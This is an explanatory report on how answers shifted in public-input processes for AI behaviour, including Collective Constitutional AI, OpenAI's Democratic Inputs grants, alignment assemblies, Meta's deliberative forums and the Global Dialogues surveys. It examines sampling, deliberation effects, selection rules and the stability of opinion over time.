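# How answers changed in public-input processes for AI behaviour: Collective Constitutional AI, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs and the alignment assemblies

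## What were these public-input processes, and in what ways can an answer change?

In a public-input process for AI behaviour, a developer, or an organisation working with one, asks members of the public how AI systems should act and tries to turn their replies into usable rules. Three such efforts began in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran Collective Constitutional AI (CCAI) with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation then newly founded by Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang. About 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on principles, and the organisers trained a language model on the result. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set up a grant program called Democratic Inputs to AI that paid ten outside teams to design and test their own processes. The Collective Intelligence Project also ran a wider series of public processes called alignment assemblies.

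All three processes responded to the fact that a small number of employees decide how a chatbot behaves. They decide because the law rarely settles what it should do when, for example, a user asks for legal advice or for an opinion of a politician. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic acknowledged its employees' role in choosing the principles it had been using: "after all, we wrote the constitution ourselves".

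### Three overlapping efforts

The alignment assemblies came first, in February 2023. In its launch post, *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project objected to the usual arrangement, in which technologists build, investors decide what to build and regulators deal with the risks. Correcting a mistake that way can take decades, and the organisation wanted to work in months. Nine months later, it explained in *Alignment Assemblies* that the organisers of each assembly have to decide what outcome they hope to change, whom they will convene, what they will ask and which tools they will use. It also admitted that most of these processes, including its own, were advisory and created little accountability.

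The Collective Intelligence Project lists five *Alignment Assemblies* pilots for 2023. Participants from the White House's Summit for Democracy discussed how generative AI might affect democracy. In a pilot for OpenAI, a US sample ranked the risks of language models. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs used an assembly to shape its policy on generative AI, and Creative Commons, the foundation behind the open copyright licences, used one to decide how to respond to AI training on licensed work. The fifth pilot was Collective Constitutional AI (CCAI).

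CCAI was itself an alignment assembly. OpenAI named the Collective Intelligence Project as a partner when it announced its grants, and both companies acknowledge Colin Megill, a co-founder of the voting platform Polis, in their accounts. When two of these efforts reach similar results, the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because the efforts may well have shared people, tools and a US sample.

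Anthropic announced CCAI on 17 October 2023, and Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) presented the full account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, at a conference the following June. The 1,002 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers wanted the model's actual behaviour to be consistent with a public's preferences for it, but acknowledged that they had no direct measure of that consistency.

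OpenAI's program was looser. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 on 25 May. Each team had to try its process on at least 500 people and publish a report by 20 October. Applicants could pick from a list of policy questions, such as when an assistant may give medical, financial or legal advice, or whom an image model should depict when a user asks for "a CEO". OpenAI confined the list to model behaviour because it could then test a modified model against an unmodified one. It wrote that better processes mattered more than the specific answers, and that it did not intend the experiments to be binding, at least for now. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a review published on 16 January, reported nearly 1,000 applicants and announced a new team, Collective Alignment, to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it in OpenAI's models.

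The ten teams did quite different things. The one-line summaries below are based mainly on OpenAI's (2023) descriptions in the program's public code repository.

| Team | Method |
|---|---|
| Case Law for AI Policy | Collects specific situations and asks experts and laypeople which AI responses would be appropriate in each |
| Collective Dialogues | Runs moderated text sessions with large groups and turns points of consensus into policy clauses |
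| Deliberation at Scale | Puts people into small video calls with an AI facilitator |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Draws out people's values in a conversation with a chatbot and arranges them in a "moral graph" that developers can use in training |
| Energize.AI's Aligned | Develops guidelines with a live crowd and a "community notes" algorithm, after Twitter's system for crowd-written corrections |
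| Generative Social Choice | Condenses many free-text opinions into a short slate of statements, with a mathematical guarantee of fair representation |
| Inclusive.AI | Lets members of underserved groups spread voting tokens over several statements, to show how strongly they feel |
| Rappler's consultation | Links online and face-to-face group discussions of polarising topics; Rappler is a Philippine news outlet |
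| Ubuntu-AI | Pays African creatives who contribute information about their designs and backgrounds to machine learning |
| Recursive Public | Adapts vTaiwan, a Taiwanese consultation method, to connect online votes with face-to-face meetings |

At the September 2023 Demo Day, which OpenAI recorded as *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), one grantee sorted the teams by whether they worked on which cases to put to people, who takes part, or how to combine the replies. The sorting is rough (Ubuntu-AI is largely about who gets paid), but each of those choices can change the answer.

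### From a written principle to a trained model

A language model learns to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. Its developer then fine-tunes it, or trains it further to behave in a particular way. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The values behind their preferences stay implicit in thousands of individual choices.

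Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, puts some of those values in writing as a list of principles, called the constitution. Training starts from a database of prompts, each with two possible responses. A grader model is given a principle, typically of the form "Choose the response that is more X", and picks the response that fits it better. These picks replace human ratings of harmlessness, but the helpfulness data still comes from human ratings. A separate preference model learns from the combined data to score responses, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to give responses that score well.

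This made the method attractive for public input. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project argued that written principles let the public both influence and understand a model's rules. Ordinary people can write a sentence about how an AI should behave far more easily than they can rate tens of thousands of responses. But the sentence affects the model only through the grader's choices. If no prompt in the database raises the subject, or if the two responses to a prompt are equally good on that point, the principle has very little effect.

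### Voting and deliberating

CCAI collected short statements on Polis, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on a statement, and can add their own for others to vote on. The organisers supply seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on; CCAI had 21. An algorithm then sorts people who voted alike into opinion groups, without using age, income or party. In CCAI it found two groups, which disagreed on, for example, whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights.

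Huang and colleagues place Polis between two schools of democratic theory. Social choice theory studies how best to combine people's existing preferences. In deliberative theory, people consider information and other people's reasons before they answer. Suppose 60 out of 100 people agree that an AI should give medical advice. A process that only adds up preferences would report 60. A deliberative process might first have the same 100 people hear from a doctor and from someone who cannot afford one, and it might then report 45 or 75. Both results are valid measures, one of current opinion and the other of opinion after deliberation.

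Anthropic called CCAI "an online deliberation process", which seems generous, since CCAI mostly added up preferences. Participants could read each other's statements, but Huang and colleagues themselves listed deliberation between participants as one of the things future work might add.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) aimed for something like a citizens' assembly that would take two weeks and cost about $10,000. A citizens' assembly can take months to arrange and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. In a collective dialogue, participants read about an issue on a platform called Remesh, write answers to open questions, and vote on other people's answers. Participants in live sessions also learn what share of the group agrees with them, but those who take part in their own time don't. Nobody can vote on hundreds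 of answers, so each participant votes on a small fraction and an algorithm estimates the rest. A good part of the agreement reported from a session is therefore based on predicted votes.

### Where an answer can change

An answer in these processes may be a vote, a typed sentence, a clause in a policy or something a model does. Six kinds of change can occur between the vote and the model's behaviour, and they are easy to confuse.

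A participant can change their mind and vote differently, for example after reading a stranger's objection. OpenAI included this in its definition of deliberation, in which people "reconsider and update their viewpoints". To detect such a change, organisers need to ask the same person the same question before and after deliberation. Preferably, they would also ask a comparison group twice without deliberation in between, since people's answers also vary at random.

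A result can change even if nobody changes their mind, because the organisers asked different people or asked on a different date. OpenAI's review reported that many teams saw public opinion change frequently, "even day-to-day". This may not mean that individuals changed their minds, since OpenAI gave no figures and did not specify whether the same people had answered on both days. Two separate samples of 250 people can easily differ by several percentage points through chance alone.

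An answer may change because the question is different, or the platform that presents it. At the Demo Day, the Generative Social Choice team described a simple case in which people can only approve or disapprove of a statement, and the wording of the question sets how much they have to like it before they approve. The question's level of detail may also matter. In *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the Case Law team asked about particular situations, such as the owner of a mobile game company who sells user data and wants a legal strategy. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) justifies this approach on the grounds that people may agree on what to do in a particular case even where they would struggle to agree on a principle. Someone with stable views could oppose legal advice from an AI in general and still want that owner to get a detailed reply.

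Organisers also decide which questions it makes sense to ask the public. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) quotes Siddarth, on the pilot with OpenAI, as saying that you cannot ask people what evaluations they would design for models. The pilot instead asked people about their worries, which someone still had to translate into evaluations.

The rule for selecting statements can also change the result, even when the votes stay the same. Organisers can count total support or, as in CCAI, look for statements that every opinion group tends to favour. Every session run by the Collective Dialogues team included a few people who thought it wrong, whatever the circumstances, to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions. Majority voting overrode them. The Generative Social Choice method would give such people a statement of their own if there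 were enough of them to qualify for one, which would change the published answer.

After selecting answers, the organisers rewrite them. CCAI's participants wrote "AI should be respectful", and the researchers made a light edit, turning it into "Choose the response that is most respectful". They also merged three separate statements, on racist or sexist remarks, on encouraging racism and on discrimination, into one principle, and it is less clear that everyone who agreed with one of the three would have agreed with the combined principle. Konya and colleagues rewrote far more heavily. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, summarised the popular answers and drafted clauses from them, the team chose among the clauses, and experts revised the draft. The team then asked the public to comment on the text and later to vote on each clause. Huang and colleagues describe no such vote for CCAI, so we know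 that its participants supported the statements they saw, but can only infer that they supported the principles used in training.

Finally, a principle may survive every earlier stage word for word, yet training on it may not change the model's behaviour. CCAI is well suited to checking this because Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The collective dialogue, by contrast, produced a policy document, and the team that wrote it measured public support for the document.

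How much anyone can learn about these six changes depends on what the organisers recorded, and most of them recorded each person's view only once. In CCAI, the 1,002 participants voted once on each statement they saw, and nobody can now find out what they thought before they logged on. Konya and colleagues wanted informed views, so they asked people about the policy issue only after the learning and discussion, and could not tell whether the session had changed anyone's mind. The later stages are better documented. Huang and colleagues released the anonymised votes and the code they used to build the constitution, and OpenAI required its grantees to publish their code and a report. Anyone can use the released votes to try a different selection rule or compare a principle with the statements behind it.

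## Did taking part change participants' own views?

Nobody can tell whether taking part in CCAI changed participants' views, because they voted only once on each statement. Some may well have changed their minds. Huang and colleagues required them to vote on 30 statements (or all of them, if there were fewer) before adding their own, so anyone who proposed a principle had already read many from other people. Someone who arrived worried about racist remarks could have left more worried about honesty, and their votes would look the same as those of someone who had held both views for years.

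CCAI also did little to inform people. In their pilots, the researchers tried to teach participants about generative AI but still had problems with the data, so they screened out anyone unfamiliar with the subject. A deliberative process, by contrast, accepts people who know nothing about the subject and gives everyone the same briefing.

### From a first dialogue to a final vote

Konya and colleagues came closer to measuring a change of mind, because in some sessions of their Collective Dialogues process they asked a question both before and after. They took one policy issue at a time, such as how an AI assistant should handle requests for medical advice, through five steps:

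1. In a first dialogue, 250 to 300 people read about AI assistants and the issue, answered open questions meant to make them weigh the trade-offs, and then suggested policies.
2. The team drafted an initial policy from the answers with the most support across demographic groups, which it judged by the lowest level of agreement in any group. GPT-4 typically produced 30 to 40 clauses, and the team kept 7 to 15 of them.
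3. Experts, whom the team found through its personal networks, suggested corrections and pointed out gaps.
4. In a second dialogue, another 250 to 300 people said what concerned them about the draft and gave reasons for and against supporting it. The team revised the draft and gathered the most widely shared reasons into a "citizens' statement".
5. In a third dialogue, 1,000 people read the final policy together with the citizens' statement, then voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

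In the drafting step, the team wanted to trace every clause to something a participant had written. GPT-4 helped find the answer that best supported each clause, then estimated how strongly the answer implied it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team multiplied this estimate by the answer's level of agreement. For example, a clause that the AI should link to reputable medical sources had an estimate of 0.8 and an agreement of 0.6, so it scored 0.48. But the participant's answer covered only users who clearly meant to make a health decision based on vaccine information, and the clause had no such condition.

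The team ran the whole process three times with US participants. Each run met the two-week target and produced around 5,000 written answers and nearly 100,000 votes.

| Issue | Participants recruited | Cost of recruiting them | Support for final policy | Support in least favourable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% |
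| Vaccines | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% |

The groups in the last column are based on age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. Konya and colleagues chose vaccines as a stress test because the subject divides Americans politically, but 87% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 72% of Republicans still supported the vaccine policy. Support for the medical advice policy differed more by gender than by party, with 80% of men and 70% of women supporting it.

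These figures are impressive for a two-week process, but many of the clauses are hard to object to. In the vaccine policy, 94% supported a clause requiring the AI always to suggest consulting a medical professional. The least popular clause in that policy, with 64% support, covers the harder case where there is no medical consensus, and requires the AI to offer a range of evidence without claiming a definitive answer. Participants were also more excited about AI than Americans in a comparable Pew survey, and people who were excited about AI were more likely to support the policies. Konya and colleagues estimated that true support could be up to 10% lower in the worst case, the final vote on medical advice. That estimate assumes that Pew's figures are accurate and still current, and that excitement about AI is the only difference that needs correcting.

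The best-documented change to any of the three policies came from doctors. An early draft of the medical policy had the AI offer options based on research from "trusted sources", without naming them. The doctors pointed out that medicine has a rough hierarchy of evidence, and the team added a clause that ranks the sources. Guidelines from medical societies come first, followed by meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies), single randomised trials, observational studies and, last, doctors' opinions. In the final vote, 64% of participants supported this clause, the second-lowest figure among the policy's eleven clauses. A nearly identical ranking in the vaccine policy got 73%.

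The experts made the policy more precise, but the public liked the precise part somewhat less than the rest. Perhaps some voters disliked seeing doctors' opinions at the bottom of the list, or didn't know what a meta-analysis was. The votes alone don't show whether either explanation is right. They also can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because the 1,000 people who voted had taken no part in the earlier dialogues.

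### Two before-and-after questions

Konya and colleagues used two questions to measure whether people changed their minds. In the first and second dialogues, they asked people whether the public has useful insight for guiding how AI assistants answer difficult questions, and asked again at the end. The share who said yes rose every time. In the third dialogue, they asked people whether they supported the policy, before and after having them evaluate each clause. Support also rose every time. The team called these results "basic evidence of deliberative state change", meaning that taking part had changed people's views.

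The claim that taking part changed participants' views seems too strong. There was no control group, so everyone who answered twice had also taken part in the activity in between. People can answer a repeated question differently because they understand it better the second time, or because they have worked out what the organisers hope to hear. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the answers moved the same way each time, but several other explanations remain.

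The question about the public's insight also measures trust in the public, rather than the views the process was meant to collect. A participant could become convinced that ordinary people are worth consulting and still hold the same opinion on whether an AI should suggest a diagnosis. Participants had also just spent the session supplying that insight, at $12 to $15 an hour, so answering "no" would have meant calling their own contribution useless. Still, the result was not guaranteed. Reading a few hundred comments by strangers online can lower one's opinion of the public, though that apparently didn't happen here.

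The question about the policy is more relevant to whether participants changed their views, but the answers are harder to interpret. Suppose a participant skims a policy of eleven clauses, finds it long and a bit vague, and says she doesn't support it. She then goes through the clauses, approves nine of them, and says yes when asked again about the whole policy. She may have learned what was in it, which is a good reason to change her mind. She may also feel that opposing the policy after approving most of it would look inconsistent.

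A small change to the design could have helped to separate the effect of reading the clauses from the effect of rating them. The team could have asked half of the participants to rate the clauses and the other half to spend the same time reading them without rating them. If support had risen equally in both halves, reading would have been the more likely cause. A larger rise among the raters would have suggested that some were staying consistent with their earlier ratings.

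In the team's guide for the third dialogue, participants vote on individual clauses before voting on the policy overall. The headline figures of 75 to 81% support are therefore probably from the second, higher measurement, taken after voting on the clauses had raised support. People who saw the same policy without voting on each clause might be less enthusiastic.

### Agreement in small video calls

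Participants in Deliberation at Scale, the grant project built on small video calls, could talk to each other instead of only reading and rating text. The team later renamed its application Common Ground. Innovation Origins' *What did OpenAI think of it?* quotes the results of the third and final test from a post by team member CeesJan Mol. The 449 participants expressed 6,835 opinions on 602 statements, most of which they had written themselves. The team was confident that people agreed on 226 of the statements.

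Mol concluded that talking on Common Ground "promotes opinion-building". That may be true, but a count of agreed statements can't establish it, because people who agree at the end of a call may have agreed before it started. The samples are also small, averaging about 11 opinions per statement. If 10 out of 11 people agree with something, the true share in a larger population could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to nearly everyone. Mol also reported complaints that some people left in the middle of a discussion, and one participant wasn't sure that the others could see their answers because nobody responded.

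### Deliberative polls with a control group

The strongest evidence on whether people's views about AI behaviour changed comes from outside these efforts, from public forums that Meta ran with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab uses deliberative polling, in which researchers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced information and a chance to discuss it, and then repeat the survey. Meta's October 2023 forum was about AI chatbots, and another in October 2024 was about AI agents, which can carry out actions for a user. According to the lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, participants discussed how agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences and how agents and users should interact.

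*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports participants' views on chatbots before and after deliberation. The forum involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States over a weekend. Each country held its own deliberation in its own language. Participants received briefing materials, vetted by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against 38 proposals. They then discussed the proposals in small groups by video. Software managed the speaking queue, prompted people who hadn't spoken and intervened when someone was uncivil. Near the end of a session, each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views.

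This study differs from the Collective Dialogues study mainly in having a control group. The polling company YouGov first surveyed about 16,000 people, and around 5,500 of them said they were interested in taking part. The researchers invited 3,974 of them to the forum and assigned the other 1,502 to the control group. People in the control group got no briefing, discussion or contact with experts, and were only asked to answer a second survey later, which 1,108 of them did.

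Both groups came from people who had said they were interested, which makes the comparison far more useful than one between volunteers and people who had refused to take part. The groups still aren't perfectly matched, since only 39% of the people invited to the forum attended, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. The forum took a weekend, and people willing to give up that time may have been more open to persuasion or more interested in AI than those who only had to fill in a form.

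Chang and colleagues subtracted the control group's change from the participants' change to account for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the day-to-day ones OpenAI reported. One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service even without informing them. Brazilian participants' average rating of this proposal fell from 5.08 to 4.02 on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The difference between the two groups' changes was 1.15 points, so the control group's average must have risen by about 0.09, and nearly all of the effect came from participants changing their ratings.

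The German result on emotional cues is less certain. The proposal would let chatbots use signs of a user's emotions to direct the conversation and offer support, provided the user knows about it. German participants raised their average rating by 0.40, but the researchers estimated the forum's effect at 0.62. The other 0.22 comes from a fall in the average rating of the control group, which only answered a survey twice. If that fall was due to chance, the forum's true effect was smaller.

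The researchers compared the groups on 36 proposals and found statistically significant effects on seven in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant results per country. So the forum did change participants' minds about some things, but the researchers detected no effect on most proposals.

Germany's results deserve more caution than the others. German participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum began, compared with three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. The largest German effect, about one point, was on whether chatbots should take information mainly from organisations in the user's own country. Participants had started at 5.32 and the control group at 6.02. Some of that gap may have been due to chance, and a chance gap tends to shrink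 when researchers measure it again, even without deliberation. The Brazilian result on past conversations doesn't have this problem, because participants started below the control group and moved further away from it.

### Which opinions moved

The table gives participants' average ratings before and after the forum for six of the proposals. The figures are not adjusted for the control group.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
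|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without informing the user | 5.08 → 4.02 | 4.14 → 3.23 | 5.04 → 4.34 | 5.11 → 4.15 |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can see and delete them | 7.95 → 8.27 | 7.60 → 7.84 | 7.32 → 8.15 | 6.98 → 7.50 |
| Be as humanlike as possible without informing the user | 3.94 → 3.32 | 2.76 → 2.07 | 3.20 → 2.78 | 3.30 → 2.76 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 6.14 → 6.54 | 5.91 → 5.96 | 5.38 → 6.27 | 5.56 → 5.66 |
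| Use emotional cues if the user knows | 6.69 → 7.16 | 7.02 → 7.42 | 5.86 → 6.57 | 6.01 → 6.13 |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 7.35 → 7.66 | 6.83 → 6.62 | 7.14 → 7.01 | 6.92 → 7.07 |

The clearest pattern is that people in all four countries turned against chatbots doing things without the user's knowledge, but became a little more willing to accept much the same behaviour when the user knew about it. Most shifts are smaller than one point on a ten-point scale, but a shift of that size can change which side has more support. Before the forum, 44% of American participants favoured using past conversations without informing the user, and 36% opposed it. Afterwards, 34% favoured it and 52% opposed it.

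Participants became less keen on one form of disclosure, however. Chang and colleagues also asked how often a chatbot should tell users that they are talking to a bot. Before the forum, a third of American participants wanted a reminder with every response, making it their most popular option. Afterwards only 19% did, and support had shifted towards occasional reminders or a single notice at registration. In Spain, support for constant reminders fell from 22% to 6%. Perhaps constant reminders sounded responsible until participants imagined using such a chatbot. This seems a good example of what deliberation can add, because a one-off survey would have recorded only the first reaction.

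On other questions, opinion in the countries moved in different directions. When asked simply whether chatbots should be humanlike, 38% of Spanish participants were in favour before the forum and 54% after it, while German participants became slightly less favourable on average. Chang and colleagues describe the Spanish result as 16% of participants changing their minds, but 16 percentage points is the net change. More people may have changed their views, in both directions, and some new supporters may have had no opinion before.

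Elsewhere, much of the change came from people who had started without an opinion. One proposal was that a chatbot with an entertaining personality should not answer questions outside that role. American support rose from 43% to 58% over the weekend, while the share who answered "don't know" fell from 24% to 13% and opposition fell by less than three points. Most of the new supporters had probably formed an opinion for the first time, which is an effect of taking part but differs from changing an existing view. On past conversations, by contrast, American support fell by almost ten points, so some people must have given up a position they had held.

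The participants learned something over the weekend. The researchers asked five factual questions before and after, including what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or state false things as if they were true. The share who answered that question correctly rose from 34% to 50% in the United States and from 40% to 60% in Germany. Half of the Americans still got it wrong, although the answer was in the briefing materials. The control group had no briefing materials, conversations or access to experts, so the researchers can't tell which of these changed people's views.

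Discussion brought some groups closer together and moved others further apart. In the United States, people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't moved slightly towards each other. In Germany, 18- to 24-year-olds and older participants moved further apart on whether chatbots should be humanlike or allowed to be offensive. Among young Brazilians, support for chatbots using past conversations without informing the user fell by about 30 percentage points. However, only about 50 Brazilians and 30 Germans were between 18 and 24, so a handful of people could account for much of the change in these groups.

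Opinions about offensive content were among the most stable. The average rating of "predictable and inoffensive by default" did not change significantly in any country. Stanford's researchers argue that unchanged opinions are also results, because people kept them after hearing opposing arguments. If CCAI's participants are at all similar, a weekend of discussion would probably not have changed their support for a broad principle such as being respectful. Their answers on disclosure or personal data would have been more likely to change. This is a guess, since the two processes put different questions to different people.

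## Would other people, or another day, have given other answers?

In its review of the grant program, OpenAI wrote that many teams found public opinion changing frequently, "even day-to-day". If opinion is that unstable, a list of principles might be out of date within days of being collected. OpenAI concluded that a process should be thorough enough to capture people's lasting values and repeated often enough to detect real changes in the others.

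But OpenAI gave no figures, and it didn't name the teams or the questions they asked. Rappler, one of the grantees, quoted the sentence in its coverage of the review but added no example. Any figures would have to be in the teams' individual reports.

Without figures, chance may well explain at least some of the change. Suppose a team questions 500 people, the minimum OpenAI required, at 50 a day for ten days, and true support for a policy stays at 50%. The results on two consecutive days would typically differ by about 8 percentage points, and about one pair of days in twenty would differ by about 20 points or more. Support would therefore appear to change from day to day even though nobody had changed their mind.

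Teams may also have compared answers to different questions. The first two dialogues run by Konya and colleagues are an example, since people reacting to a draft policy will raise different points from people starting without one.

Asking the same people twice would remove the differences between samples, but their answers could still vary. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) criticises researchers who question people only once to learn their moral preferences, since people could answer differently on another day because their mood, decision strategy or opinion had changed. Psychologists check for this with test-retest reliability, which measures how closely people's answers match when they take the same questionnaire again.

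### Two years of daily answers

Opinion on AI in general seems to move slowly. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated survey in which 11 Americans, a new group each day, rate how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". An updated version of the paper covers 8,551 people from April 2024 to May 2026. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the last 30.

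Jones estimated that support rose until about April 2025, then fell by 0.98 points a year, or less than 0.003 of a point a day. The daily averages varied far more than that, and his trend explains only about a quarter of their variation. Much of the rest is probably noise, as expected with groups of 11.

Such a slow drift in opinion can't explain noticeable daily changes in the grant teams' results, unless opinion was much less settled in 2023 or people's views on specific policies are less stable than their views on AI as a whole. Either is possible. Most people have probably spent more time deciding whether they like AI than what it should tell users when doctors disagree about a vaccine.

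A fall of half a point in two years matters for a developer that wants to keep using the same document. The political pattern also changed. From December 2024 onwards, Republicans in Jones's survey supported AI development more, on average, than Democrats did. A process that selects statements with support across parties might therefore select different ones in 2026 than it would have in 2023.

### Whom the grant teams could reach

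Who takes part can easily matter more than the day they are asked. Jones also asked people how willing they were to take risks, from 0 to 10, and support for AI development was about 0.2 points higher for each extra point. Two people three points apart on risk would therefore differ by about 0.6 points in support, more than the fall in average support over two years. If one recruitment method attracts more risk-tolerant people than another, its results will look more favourable to AI.

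According to OpenAI, some grant teams similarly found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behave. This is the bias that Konya and colleagues tried to estimate. Balancing the sample by age or gender doesn't solve the problem, because an optimistic 60-year-old fills a place reserved for 60-year-olds as well as a pessimistic one does.

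Most teams also had serious difficulty recruiting people across the digital divide, because the recruitment platforms they consulted mostly didn't reach those people. Researchers often try to correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. If a group makes up 10% of the population but only 2% of the sample, each of its members counts five times. The result then depends heavily on a few people. As Hadfield and Konya (2026) explain in *The Global Representativeness Index*, no weighting can correct for a group that is missing altogether.

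Rappler held sessions both online and in person to reach more people. It ran over a dozen consultations from September to November 2023, with participants from all over the Philippines. People moderated some of the discussions, and ChatGPT moderated others as a character named Rai, in a chat room called aiDialogue. The consultations produced at least 95 initial policy ideas, but Rappler found that language models struggled to turn ideas into enforceable policies and that human experts would have to add detail.

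Transcription errors could also misrepresent the people who did attend. Rappler used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition tool, to transcribe the discussions with human moderators. Some of Whisper's errors in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, three major languages of the Philippines, significantly altered the meaning of what participants had said.

Participants found the discussions with human moderators more engaging, meaningful and trustworthy than those with Rai, so the transcription errors affected the format they preferred. Rappler didn't report the number of errors, so it's hard to judge how much they changed the overall results. A speaker of the language could correct them by checking each transcript against the recording, but that would use up much of the time Whisper saved.

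### Who took part in CCAI

For CCAI, Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 people through the survey company PureSpectrum, matching the US adult population in age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't also balance the sample by race, because they depended on the company's demographic tracking tools. This gap is unfortunate because participants were asked to vote on statements about racism and marginalised communities.

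The screen for familiarity with generative AI had two questions: which topics people had discussed with friends or family in the last month, and which they had read news articles about in the last four months. The options for the first question included generative AI, the economy and TikTok. In the main text of their paper, Huang and colleagues say the screen asked whether people had read about generative AI or discussed it, but in the appendix they say they invited people who chose it in answer to both questions. This stricter rule would exclude someone who reads about AI every week but hasn't discussed it with friends or family in the last month.

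The screen reduced the spam that the researchers had seen in their pilots. They assumed that it would not bias the sample too much, because a Pew survey had found in March 2023 that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. This seems too optimistic, since that figure still leaves out 42% of Americans. The screen also required much more than having heard of ChatGPT, as participants had to have recently read an article about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family. Awareness had probably grown by the time of CCAI, but the screen may still have excluded most American adults.

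It is harder to guess how this affected the answers. People who follow AI news may like AI more than others do, or they may worry about it more because of what they have read. They probably also know more about what chatbots get wrong, which could have made them keener on statements about accuracy or bias. A broad statement such as "AI should be respectful" would presumably have done well with almost any sample.

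Huang and colleagues could have tested the screen's effect by letting a few hundred people who failed it vote separately. They could also have tried an ordinary attention check, such as a question that tells people which answer to choose. This might have kept out much of the spam but not the people who don't follow AI news. They recommended teaching communities that have had little contact with generative AI more about what it can and can't do.

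Even another 1,002 people who passed the same screen would have produced somewhat different results. With 275 statements left after moderation, the average statement received at most about 139 votes. If 80% of the eligible population agreed with a statement, chance alone could have put agreement among that many voters between about 73% and 87%. The most popular statements would probably still have been included, but some just above the cut-off could have changed places with others just below it.

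### The same questions around the world

As far as its published account shows, nobody has repeated CCAI with a new sample, but the Collective Intelligence Project has since built a repeatable survey. In *Global Dialogues*, the organisation said it would recruit people through the online platform Prolific and have them deliberate on Remesh for 15 to 60 minutes. It planned to ask the same core questions in every round and let AI companies, governments and other partners add their own.

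Hadfield and Konya checked how well the first seven rounds matched the world's population. Their index compares each group's share of the sample, *p*, with its share of the population, *q*:

GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

Suppose 60% of the world's people live in one country and 40% in a second, while the sample is split 80 to 20. The differences add up to 0.4, and half of that is 0.2, so the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. For the sample to match the world, one participant in five would have to come from the second country instead of the first. The last column of the table gives this share for the actual rounds, based on the index's scores by country.

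| Round | Participants | Countries | Participants who would have to come from a different country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,280 | about 60 | 41% |
| 2 | 1,105 | about 55 | 43% |
| 3 | 971 | 63 | 38% |
| 4 | 1,050 | 57 | 36% |
| 5 | 1,057 | about 60 | 41% |
| 6 | 1,037 | about 60 | 41% |
| 7 | 1,022 | 65 | 42% |

The participants match the world's population almost perfectly by gender and fairly well by continent. The match is much worse when country, gender and age are combined, with an average score of 0.34, which Hadfield and Konya class as poor. This is partly because each round has only about 1,000 participants to cover 2,699 such groups, but a perfectly allocated sample of that size could still score 0.79. The Collective Intelligence Project nevertheless calls its participants "a representative sample of the globe" in *How the World Lives with AI*.

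The mismatch matters because answers seem to differ greatly between regions. *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that agreement with a question about AI's effect on personal relationships ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. These extremes may be unreliable, since Central Asia has only about 1% of the world's people and a proportional sample of 1,000 would include about ten people from there. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole 75-point gap.

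Two questions show how stable the answers were over time: whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives, and whether people trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives results for the fourth round, in May 2025. The Collective Intelligence Project has published combined figures for rounds three, four and six, which ran from March to August, and an index for the year.

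| Rounds | AI could make better decisions | Trust their chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Round 4 only | 38% | 58% |
| Rounds 3, 4 and 6 combined | 38% | 50% |
| 2025 index | 37% | 55% |

Agreement that AI could make better decisions looks very stable across three rounds, although the rounds included some of the same people. In *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project reported that slightly more people agreed each time, but three results would come out in rising order one time in six even if opinion had not changed. The post also describes "the global public" as consistently reporting that AI could make better decisions, which is an odd description because fewer than four in ten people agreed.

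Trust in chatbots looks less stable. If 58% trusted their chatbot in round four and 50% did across rounds three, four and six, the other two rounds must have averaged about 46%. A 12-point gap is too large to be chance with samples of this size. Trust may have risen and fallen again within five months, but it seems at least as likely that the two publications counted the answers differently.

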